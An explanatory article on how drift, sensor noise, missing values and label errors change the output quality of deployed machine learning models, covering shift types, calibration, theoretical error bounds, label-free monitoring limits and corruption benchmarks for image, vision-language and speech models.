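# How noise and new data after deployment change the quality of machine learning outputs, and how to maintain it

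## What can change after a model goes into use

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its makers collect past cases with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers closely enough. Deployment is the period when the trained model works on live data. For example, a bank's model scores card payments for fraud, a hospital's estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, and a car's marks pedestrians in camera images.

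Test results from before deployment apply afterward only if the live cases resemble the test cases in both their mix and how accurately they were measured. Sooner or later that resemblance fades, because shoppers change their habits, sensors wear out, thieves adapt, or a clerk starts filling in a form differently. The model stays the same unless somebody retrains it, and its output quality (how good its outputs are by some stated measure) may fall, hold steady or occasionally rise.

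Take a card-fraud filter. For each payment it receives inputs, x: the amount, the country, the time of day, the type of shop. The label, y, is the correct answer, fraud or genuine. Labels come late, perhaps when a customer disputes a charge a month afterwards, and for many payments nobody ever checks. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and answer, and it splits into two factors:

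P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

Drift is any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) over time. This distribution can be written as P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each sort of payment occurs and P(y | x) is the chance that a payment with those particulars is fraud. The filter's score is an estimate of that chance. The distribution can also be written as P(y) P(x | y), where P(y) is the overall fraud rate and P(x | y) describes what fraudulent and genuine payments typically look like.

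### Three kinds of drift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. In the holiday season the bank's customers make far more payments abroad, but a foreign payment of a given size at a given kind of shop is as likely to be fraud as it was in March. A filter with a good estimate of P(y | x) everywhere would need no correction. However, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out that the training data may have included few examples from some region of the inputs that has since become common, so the estimate there may be poor and now affects more predictions.

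In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a data breach might put thousands of stolen card numbers on the market and raise the fraud rate from 0.1% to 1%, while fraudulent payments look the same as before. P(y | x) also changes, even though the meaning of "fraud" does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given payment is fraud equal the overall odds of fraud times a ratio that depends only on P(x | y). Since that ratio is fixed, the odds for every payment rise by the same factor, here about ten.

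Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers that a new overall rate cannot account for. Suppose thieves discover that small grocery purchases attract no attention. A €12 grocery payment at noon used to be almost certainly genuine but now carries a real risk of fraud, while a large electronics purchase is no more suspect than before. Adjusting all the filter's scores by the same factor will not correct them, because the error differs between payments.

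The literature does not use these terms consistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the definitions then in use and found covariate shift defined with P(y | x) fixed in some papers and with P(y | x) changing in another. Their own formal definitions match the ones above, though they call label shift "prior probability shift", but their closing summary wrongly holds P(y | x) fixed for label shift. They also tie covariate shift to problems where the inputs determine the answer, and label shift to problems where the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. They put card fraud in the first group, which would rule out label shift for a fraud filter. That seems too strict, since a person holding a stolen card shops differently because the card is stolen.

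Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that these kinds of change usually occur in combination. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give a medical example in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. An epidemic changes how many people have a disease, but mutations and partly effective vaccines also change the symptoms, so neither P(y | x) nor P(x | y) stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add that any kind of change is possible when there are adversaries such as fraudsters and spammers.

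The live inputs alone cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes this point about label shift and covariate shift, which under its assumptions cannot be distinguished from the data alone. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A model predicts an outcome from a sensor reading z, and its best prediction in training is z/2. In use, the readings follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2. If the sensor works as before and the outcomes themselves have risen, the right prediction is z/2 + 1 and the average outcome is 2. Under covariate shift, z/2 is still right and the average outcome is 1. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowledge of the sensor or new labels.

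### Noise and missing values

Input noise is random error in what the model receives, such as a mistyped amount, a location that is off by a street, or jitter from a cheap sensor. Missing inputs are fields that should hold a value but don't. Label noise is error in the recorded answers, such as a fraudulent charge that the bank filed as genuine because the customer never noticed it. Label noise is one reason to use a probability, P(y | x), instead of a fixed rule that assigns one answer to each x. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as a random draw given x, which allows for wrong labels and for causes missing from x.

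A change in noise level causes trouble because it changes the distribution of the data. Noise that stays at the same level is not drift, and a model trained on noisy readings has, in effect, already discounted them. Suppose a true quantity varies around zero with variance 1, and the instrument adds independent noise of variance 0.25, both normally distributed. The best guess at the true value is then 0.8 times the reading. If the instrument ages until the noise variance is 1, the best guess becomes 0.5 times the reading. The readings are now more spread out, so P(x) has changed. Each reading also carries less information about the true value, so the relation between x and anything that depends on the true value has changed too.

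Noise is often classified as covariate shift. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, classifies sensor faults and image corruption this way, and González and colleagues do the same for a partly damaged sensor. This is often reasonable for images, since a speckled photograph of a pedestrian still plainly shows a pedestrian and only the input's appearance has changed. But noise in a single number in a medical record destroys information that can't be recovered from that number, so classifying it as covariate shift is usually wrong.

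Missing values have the same problem, and *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) shows when it arises. The paper gives the example of a regional healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the provider had not been told. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump suddenly even though nobody's health had changed. When the record flags which values are missing, and the gaps occur at random or depend only on fields that are always complete, the change counts as covariate shift. If the record uses zero for both "no" and "not asked", the change is neither covariate shift nor label shift.

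A model can become nearly useless when different inputs start to go missing. Zhou and colleagues consider two inputs that carry the same signal. In training, one is almost always missing, so a linear model puts its weight on the other. Later the pattern reverses, and the input the model relies on is almost always missing. Its error then approaches that of guessing the average every time, even though the other input now supplies the same signal.

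### Two routes for new data

A deployed system can use new data as inputs to a fixed model or as material for updating the model. With a fixed model, a noisy payment record may get a bad score, but the next clean record gets the score it would have had anyway. Updating changes the model itself, so errors in the new data can persist in every later output. For example, a wrong label affects only the measurement of the filter's accuracy while the model is fixed, but once the bank retrains on that label, it can also affect how the filter scores later payments. Updating can therefore restore lost quality or do harm, depending on the data used.

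These changes also affect each other. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "performative drift" for change caused by the model's own use, such as when a patient triage system alters when and which patients arrive. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a related problem in credit scoring. Applicants whom the old model turned down never get a loan, so no one learns whether they would have repaid, and they are missing from the next model's training data. A fraud filter that blocks payments may well create the same gap in its own future training data.

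### Measures of output quality

The error rate is the share of cases the model gets wrong. It is easy to understand, but a low error rate can be misleading. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a filter that approves every payment has an error rate of only 1%, even though it catches no fraud.

Many models output a score or a probability, and a person or a rule then acts on the cases above some threshold. Two properties of those scores matter. The first is discrimination, which is how well they rank positive cases (here, frauds) above negative ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment has a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

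Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: among payments with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should turn out to be fraud. Analysts often summarise it by regressing the outcomes on the model's own predictions:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (predicted log-odds)

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with risks set too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough. The calibration intercept is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk overall.

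The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged even though the probabilities are now badly off. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models for ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease that were checked on 2 million patients. They ranked people about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk, which made it the worse model for deciding whom to treat. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

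A change in input noise can improve a model's ranking while worsening its calibration, or the reverse. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated a model with one input, training it on 2,000 cases and testing it on 2,000 more. They repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of noise levels. With equal noise in both samples, the calibration slope was 1. When the test inputs were noisier than the training inputs, the average AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the median slope fell to 0.38. With that slope and an intercept near zero, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 70%. When the test inputs were cleaner, the AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the slope rose to about 3.1, meaning the predicted probabilities were far too close together. These simulated effects are fairly large because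 the model had only one input. They were smaller when the model had a second input whose measurement did not change.

### The same test when positives become rare

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a model's alarms less reliable even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of negative cases that don't. Suppose a fraud filter has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the fraud rate drops from 10% to 1%. The share of alarms that are actual fraud then falls from 50% to about 8%.

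| Per 1,000 payments | 10% fraudulent | 1% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | about 8% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |

The filter is the same program with the same sensitivity and specificity. Its error rate hasn't moved either. Yet the staff who follow up its alarms used to find fraud every second time and now find it about once in twelve. The general formula, which *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* applies to hospital alarm systems, is

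share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of positive cases. Very good tests don't escape it. With 99% sensitivity and 96% specificity, only about a third of alarms are right at a prevalence of 2%.

The same change also affects calibration. Suppose the filter also gives probabilities, which were exactly right at a 10% fraud rate. At 1%, the true odds of fraud for every payment are one eleventh of the odds implied by the filter's probability. The calibration slope is still 1 and the AUROC is unchanged, but the intercept falls from 0 to about −2.4, the natural logarithm of one eleventh. González and colleagues note that, for this reason, a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated at two different prevalences.

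This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, as pure label shift requires. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the two as stable for practical purposes but notes that they can vary with prevalence in real studies. A disease that becomes rarer may also become milder, and milder cases are harder to detect.

### Drift and degradation

Drift is a change in the data, while degradation is a fall in output quality over time, whatever its cause. People use the words interchangeably, which leads them to retrain working models because the data has drifted and to trust models that have degraded for other reasons.

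Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if the model's expected loss on live data exceeds its loss on the original data by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and benign otherwise. In one of their examples of a benign shift, there are two classes of points, each normally distributed with unit variance, and their centres are 4 units apart. The positive class shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%, which is a large label shift. A boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so the overall error rate stays at about 2.3%. Drift without loss of quality also occurs in replays of real dated records.

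A change that is benign by one measure may not be by another. Suppose a model for those two classes gave correct probabilities when 70% of cases were positive. If that share fell to 30%, the model would overstate the odds of a positive more than fivefold, even though its error rate held steady. That counts as degradation only if someone uses the probabilities.

Measured quality can also fall when the model has not got worse. Suppose a filter is wrong on 5% of payments, and the bank checks it against labels that are wrong 10% of the time, at random. The filter will disagree with the labels on 14% of payments. If the labels had been clean the year before, the measured error rate would have nearly tripled entirely because of the labels.

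## What theory says about noise, drift and error

### Input noise and a fixed model

The effect of input noise is easiest to work out for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: f(x) = w·x + b. Suppose the model receives x + e in place of x, where e is random error. Its prediction moves by w·e, and its expected squared error becomes

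E[(y − f(x) − w·e)²] = E[(y − f(x))²] − 2E[(y − f(x))(w·e)] + E[(w·e)²]

The middle term is zero if the noise averages zero and is independent of the inputs and the answer. If the noise also has the same variance s² in every input, and the errors in different inputs are independent of each other, the last term is s² times the sum of the squared weights, written s²‖w‖². So

error with noise = error without noise + s²‖w‖²

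With weights of 3 and 4, ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has variance 0.01, so it adds 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 to the squared error, whatever the model's error was before.

The addition depends heavily on whether the inputs' errors are independent. If both inputs come from the same faulty thermometer and share its error, the prediction moves by 7 times that error and the addition is 0.49. With weights of 3 and −4, the shared errors nearly cancel and the addition is only 0.01.

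The ageing instrument from the previous section shows what retraining can and cannot recover. With the old weight of 0.8, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.64s², which rises from 0.20 to 0.68 as the instrument ages. Refitting the weight to 0.5 brings it down to 0.50. So 0.30 of the rise is lost information that no retraining brings back, and the other 0.18 is the cost of an outdated weight. (The weight was below 1 in the first place because training on noisy inputs acts as a penalty on large weights.)

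A nonlinear model's slope varies from point to point. For small noise, f(x + e) is close to f(x) plus the local slope times e, so the added error is about s² times the average squared steepness, E‖∇f(x)‖². Curvature also adds a term proportional to s², but this term averages to zero if the model's predictions are right on average at every x. A logistic model, for example, turns a weighted sum into a probability p and has steepness p(1 − p)‖w‖. With the weights and noise above, the added squared error is roughly 0.015 for predictions near 50% and less than 0.0001 for predictions near 99%.

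The approximation fails for yes/no decisions, because the output is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps. The chance that noise flips a decision depends on the case's distance from the boundary. With weights of 3 and 4, a case whose weighted sum is 1 above the threshold lies 1/5 = 0.2 from the boundary, or two standard deviations of the noise, and normal noise flips its answer about 2% of the time. For a case only 0.25 above the threshold, the answer flips about 31% of the time. The change in error rate therefore depends on how many cases lie near the boundary, which w and s alone don't determine.

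### How much past data to use

A bank that retrains its fraud filter has to decide how far back the training data should go. Old records describe habits that customers and thieves have since dropped, but a handful of recent records gives a noisy picture. The simplest version of the problem is to estimate a mean that rises by D at every step, from one observation per step with independent noise of variance s². Averaging the last r observations leaves noise of variance s²/r. Those observations are about r/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags the current mean by about Dr/2. Squaring the lag and adding the two parts gives

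squared error ≈ s²/r + D²r²/4

The derivative with respect to r is −s²/r² + D²r/2, and it is zero at

best r = (2s²/D²)^(1/3)

For s = 1 and D = 0.01 the best window is about 27 steps:

| Window r | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |

If s doubles to 2, the best window grows to about 43 steps, and if D doubles instead, it shrinks to about 17. More noise therefore makes the best window longer and faster drift makes it shorter, but the cube root weakens both effects. For example, drift eight times as fast only cuts the best window to a quarter.

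These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the mean moves steadily in one direction. If each step goes up or down at random, the steps partly cancel, the drift part becomes about D²r/3, and the best window is √3·s/D, or about 173 steps for the same s and D. If the drift were steady, fitting a trend line would be more accurate than taking a plain average.

Late labels increase the error. If the newest label is 30 steps old, the lag becomes D(30 + r/2). With s = 1 and D = 0.01, the best window falls to about 16 steps and the squared error rises from 0.055 to about 0.21. Most of this error comes from the delay, which changing the window cannot remove.

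Many systems replace the window with a moving average, which shifts the estimate a fraction α of the way toward each new observation. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) analyses this method for a drifting class frequency, where the error from noise grows with √α and the error from lag grows with 1/α. Minimising their sum gives a memory, 1/α, that grows as the two-thirds power of the ratio of noise to drift, as r does above.

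### Guarantees for learning under drift

Theorists have studied this trade-off for whole classifiers since the early 1990s. David Helmbold and Philip Long kept the distribution of the inputs fixed and let the correct rule drift. Peter Bartlett let the joint distribution of inputs and answers drift, with a limit Δ on the change from one step to the next. As Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) explain in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, a classifier trained on the latest r examples then has an excess error of order at most

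√(ν/r) + rΔ

Excess error is the gap between this classifier and the best one of its class on current data. The VC dimension, ν, measures the flexibility of the class as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The best r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an excess error of order (νΔ)^(1/3). The formula for r has the same cube root as before, with flexibility in place of noise. Long showed that this error rate is achievable, and Barve and Long showed that no method can beat it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The dependence on Δ^(1/3) also appears in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), for linear classifiers trained on partly wrong labels.

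The worst case can be much worse than what a user would see. With ν = 10, Δ = 0.001 and every hidden constant set to 1, the formula gives an excess error bound of about 0.41 even at the best r. For comparison, a coin flip on a yes/no question has an error of 0.5. The bound is this high for a change of only 0.1% per step because it has to cover a sequence in which every change does harm in the same direction.

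Part of the slack comes from how the theory measures drift. Bartlett's limit is on the L1 distance, which adds up every difference between two distributions, including differences that affect no model anyone would use. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replaced it with the discrepancy: the largest change in expected loss between the two distributions, taken over all models in the class. If the discrepancy between consecutive steps is at most Δ, training on the last m examples gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, an excess error of at most

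4R_m + (m + 1)Δ + 2M√(log(2/δ)/(2m))

R_m is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on m examples, and M is the largest possible loss. As m increases, the first and last terms shrink and the middle term grows. For squared error, the bound is still too cautious. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) points out that the actual excess error depends on the square of the drift, as in the calculation for a moving mean, while discrepancy bounds depend on the drift itself. A lag of 0.1 in an estimated mean adds 0.01 to the squared error, but the discrepancy is on the order of 0.1.

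All of these window lengths require knowing Δ in advance, which is unrealistic. Mazzetto and Upfal removed that requirement. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r by finding the model in the class whose average loss differs most between the two sets. If sampling error could explain the difference, the window doubles, and otherwise it stays at r. The resulting guarantee is within a constant factor of the best window's, apart from a very small extra term. However, the proof inflates the sampling error 21-fold, so it supports the rate at which the method's error grows more than any particular error figure. The comparison is also computationally hard for many kinds of model. A later method, in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025), needs less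 computation, but its error bound is larger by a factor of order log n for n examples.

An adaptive algorithm helps most when changes cancel out. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the correct labels in two tiny regions flip back and forth, so the distribution changes by Δ at every step, but past distributions are never more than Δ from the current one. A fixed window chosen from Δ guarantees only an error of order Δ^(1/3), or 0.1 for Δ = 0.001. The adaptive algorithm keeps using old data, so it guarantees an error of order Δ plus a sampling error that shrinks as records accumulate.

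Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, took a less pessimistic route. They assumed that drift consists of many small, random changes, and derived the average excess error for large samples instead of a worst-case bound. Each past period k gets a weight β_k in training, and the excess error is

(drift part + sampling part) × difficulty of the problem

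The drift part is the expected squared gap between the next period's random shift and the weighted mix of past shifts. The sampling part is proportional to the sum of β_k²/n_k, where n_k is the number of examples in period k. Some common ways of weighting data are special cases. Pooling all the data is best when sampling error dominates. When drift dominates, the best weights favour the latest period or decay exponentially with age, depending on how each shift relates to earlier ones.

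Their tests suggest that the assumption is at least useful. They used the method to retrain the last stage of image models on American yearbook photos from before 1970, then tested the models on later photos. Accuracy improved for 10 of 11 starting models, and rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for the one with ordinary training. In volatility forecasts for 15 stock indices, the method beat equal weights and a ten-week window but did about as well as ordinary exponential weights, so someone who already uses those would probably gain little. The model also leaves out predictable change, so trends and seasons need separate treatment.

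None of this work gives the drift rate of a real system, which is hard to measure. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that when a detector reports drift, usually nobody can verify that the underlying concept changed. Better accuracy after adding a detector doesn't prove that it did, because a detector that goes off often also triggers frequent retraining on recent data, which can improve accuracy by itself.

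### A bound on error in a new domain

Another line of theory ignores the path between training and use and compares only the two endpoints. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any yes/no classifier h in a class H,

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The divergence d depends only on the inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. Half the divergence, ½d, is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. The last term, λ, is the error on the old data plus the error on the new data for h*, the classifier in H that makes this sum smallest.

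On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree on new inputs at a rate at most ½d higher than on old inputs. On old data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate no higher than the sum of their errors on old data. Adding these terms proves the bound. If h's error on old data is 5%, ½d is 10 percentage points and λ is 4%, its error on new data is at most 19%.

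Ordinary testing gives the old error. Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs, in principle by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new. But the theorem adds a large safety margin to the estimate. For a class with VC dimension 10 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.57 with 10,000 inputs from each domain, which makes the bound useless. With a million from each, it falls to about 0.07.

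The λ term is a bigger obstacle because computing it requires labels from the new domain. Concept drift also affects this term. When thieves switch to small grocery purchases without changing the overall mix of payments, the old error and d stay the same and only λ rises.

Assuming covariate shift does not get around this. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) placed old and new cases alternately along a line, with every old case labelled 0 and every new case labelled 1. No point occurs in both sets, so a single labelling rule fits both and covariate shift formally holds. The classifiers are thresholds that label points 1 to the left of a cut-off and 0 to the right. With 1,000 points of each kind, ½d is only 0.001, yet any threshold that is perfect on the old data is wrong on at least 99.9% of the new. The example is artificial, since real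 labels rarely alternate so finely, but it shows that similar inputs and an unchanged labelling rule do not guarantee accuracy on new data. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed with a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that training a model so that its internal features look alike in both domains does not guarantee it either.

### Why monitoring without labels has a blind spot

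If P(y | x) changes after training but the mix of payments reaching the fraud filter stays the same, a monitor without labels cannot detect the change better than chance. It can use the inputs, the filter's scores and confidence, or the disagreement between several fixed models, but all of these depend only on the inputs. Their distribution is therefore the same whether or not P(y | x) has changed, however much data the monitor collects. Any alarm rule goes off with the same probability in both cases, so a monitor that catches this change 80% of the time must also raise a false alarm 80% of the time when nothing has changed.

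Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, put a number on the limit for monitors that see only scores computed from inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct silence, and for such a monitor it is at most

½(1 + V)

V is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole batch of inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. At V = 0 the monitor is at chance, 50%, and at V = 0.2 it can reach at most 60%. In a check on 10,000 small photographs, an average of per-image scores detected image corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. As the argument requires, the AUROC was exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed, and pure concept drift produced exactly zero change in every label-free measure in the tests in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence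 Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

Pure concept drift is probably uncommon. When thieves start using grocery shops, for example, grocery payments also increase, so the inputs change too and a monitor may detect it. But detecting the change doesn't show how much quality has fallen. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on unlabeled new data can be worked out only if an assumption about the shift determines the new P(y | x).

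A toy example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose 10% of payments are fraudulent, 80% of frauds and 10% of genuine payments come from abroad, and a filter flags every foreign payment. Then 17% of payments are foreign, and the filter is wrong on 11% of all payments. Now suppose the foreign share rises to 31%. Under label shift, the fraud rate is 30% and the filter's error is 13%. Under covariate shift, the fraud rate is about 16% and the error is about 18%. As with the sensor readings in the previous section, the inputs are consistent with both kinds of shift, so any method that estimates quality without labels has to assume one or the other, even if only implicitly.

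A modest number of labels can reveal a rise in errors that would be missed without them. Suppose the filter's error rate has doubled from 5% to 10% and the bank checks 200 randomly chosen payments. An alarm set at 16 or more errors would catch the rise about 86% of the time, and would go off less than 5% of the time if the error rate were still 5%.

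## Experiments that add noise to a model's inputs

A short formula gives the effect of input noise on a linear model's output quality. Nobody can write out the equivalent for a large neural network, so researchers measure the effect. They take a test set with known answers, corrupt its inputs with a known kind and amount of noise, run the same model on the clean and corrupted versions, and plot output quality against the amount of noise. Because the model and the correct answers stay fixed, a fall in quality larger than chance would produce must come from the corruption.

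These experiments only work if the corruption doesn't change the correct answer. Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but mirroring a photograph changes the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?"

### ImageNet-C and its measure

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern that most of these experiments still follow. They corrupted the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object, in 15 ways. Three are noise in the narrow sense (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four represent weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are classed as "digital" (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, from negligible to severe, for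 a total of 75 corrupted versions of the test set. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions, because earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur or noise didn't generalise to others.

The benchmark, ImageNet-C, has its own score. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

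Dividing a model's error by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption type, since fog is harder than a change in brightness. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages these ratios over the 15 types. A relative version subtracts each model's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing, so it measures how much corruption increases a model's error.

The two versions of corruption error can differ considerably. Suppose a model gets 20% of clean photographs wrong and averages 50% errors in fog, where AlexNet averages 80%. Its corruption error is 50/80, or about 63%. The relative version compares how much each model's error rises from clean photographs to fog. This model's error rises by 30 points and AlexNet's rises by 36.5, from 43.5%, so the relative corruption error is 30/36.5, or about 82%. Of the model's 30-point advantage over AlexNet in fog,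 23.5 points were already present on clean photographs.

The early results had the same pattern. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a standard network of the late 2010s, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%. But ResNet-50's relative score was 105%, meaning that corruption increased its error slightly more than it had increased AlexNet's. Some later designs did better. ResNeXt-50 had nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50 and a relative score of 88.6%. These networks are obsolete, but the 2019 measures are still in use. Their main weakness is that they add up the results for the five severities, so they don't show how error changes with severity, which users often need to know.

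### Images and vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and output an answer. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters under 133 image corruption settings, keeping the questions fixed. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, the nine models in the main comparison got 85% to 91% right with clean images. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of the 42 mild settings lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

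The exceptions are hard to predict from how an image looks to a person. Mild glass blur, which leaves the picture easy for a human to recognise, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.6 for strong darkening. Each model's worst setting lowered its score by between 26 and 34 points, and was usually strong resampling (changing the image's resolution and interpolating the pixels) or strong elastic stretching. So a software update that changes how a system resizes its images may do more damage than poor lighting. Saxena and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models process an image as a grid of small patches, and blur and stretching scramble the contents of those patches. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

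Severe shot noise, the ordinary sensor noise that makes photographs taken in poor light look grainy, lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for Google's Gemma model and by 5.1 points for the Qwen family. Model size did not predict which models lost more accuracy.

Some of the other large losses deserve less weight because the test itself probably caused at least part of them. Turning images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1, but such changes may also alter the correct answer to a question about position or colour.

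A model can also look robust because it hardly uses the image. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge. They call this drop the "visual gain" and divide each loss from corruption by it. On MMBench, strong resampling removed 65.6% of the visual gain. On MMMU-Pro, one small Qwen model had an average loss of −6.8% of its visual gain, and the researchers conclude that corruption improved its answers. However, its visual gain was 7.1 points, so the improvement was about half a point on 532 questions, which is well within chance.

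Accuracy can also hide damage. If the probability a model gives the right option falls from 0.9 to 0.5 but is still the highest, accuracy stays the same even though the answer has much weaker support. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 13 models gave to every answer option under 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities a worse guide to whether the answer was right. The 849 questions were deliberately chosen from a pool of 4,000 for their sensitivity to corruption. The answers of all three small models used for screening varied under corruption on only 1,750 of the pool's questions, so the size of these effects does not carry over to ordinary questions.

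### Speech and background sound

Speech researchers count errors in words. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken, and it can exceed 100% if a system outputs enough words that nobody said. (For Chinese, Japanese and Korean they count characters.)

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, corrupted real recordings in several ways and ran them through seven systems, from Whisper Large V3 to Gemini 3 Pro. Their average results for English were:

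| Condition | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Mobile phone codec (GSM) | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Short gaps filled with noise | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Clipping (overloaded microphone) | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |

In the gaps row, three to five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, had little effect on transcripts of read speech but made transcripts of conversation nearly useless. They raised the error rate by about 120 points in Japanese and Korean conversation and by 10 in Chinese. A test that used only read English would have missed this. The recordings were still intelligible, since people who listened to samples from the benchmark had an average error of 4.7%.

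Tay and colleagues also plotted the error of one system, Qwen2-Audio, as echo increased. The average error rose gradually, but the error on the worst tenth of recordings rose faster. The average can therefore look acceptable at a level of echo that already ruins some users' requests. Tay and colleagues propose setting a working limit where the curve for the worst cases bends upward. Beyond that limit, a system might decline to transcribe.

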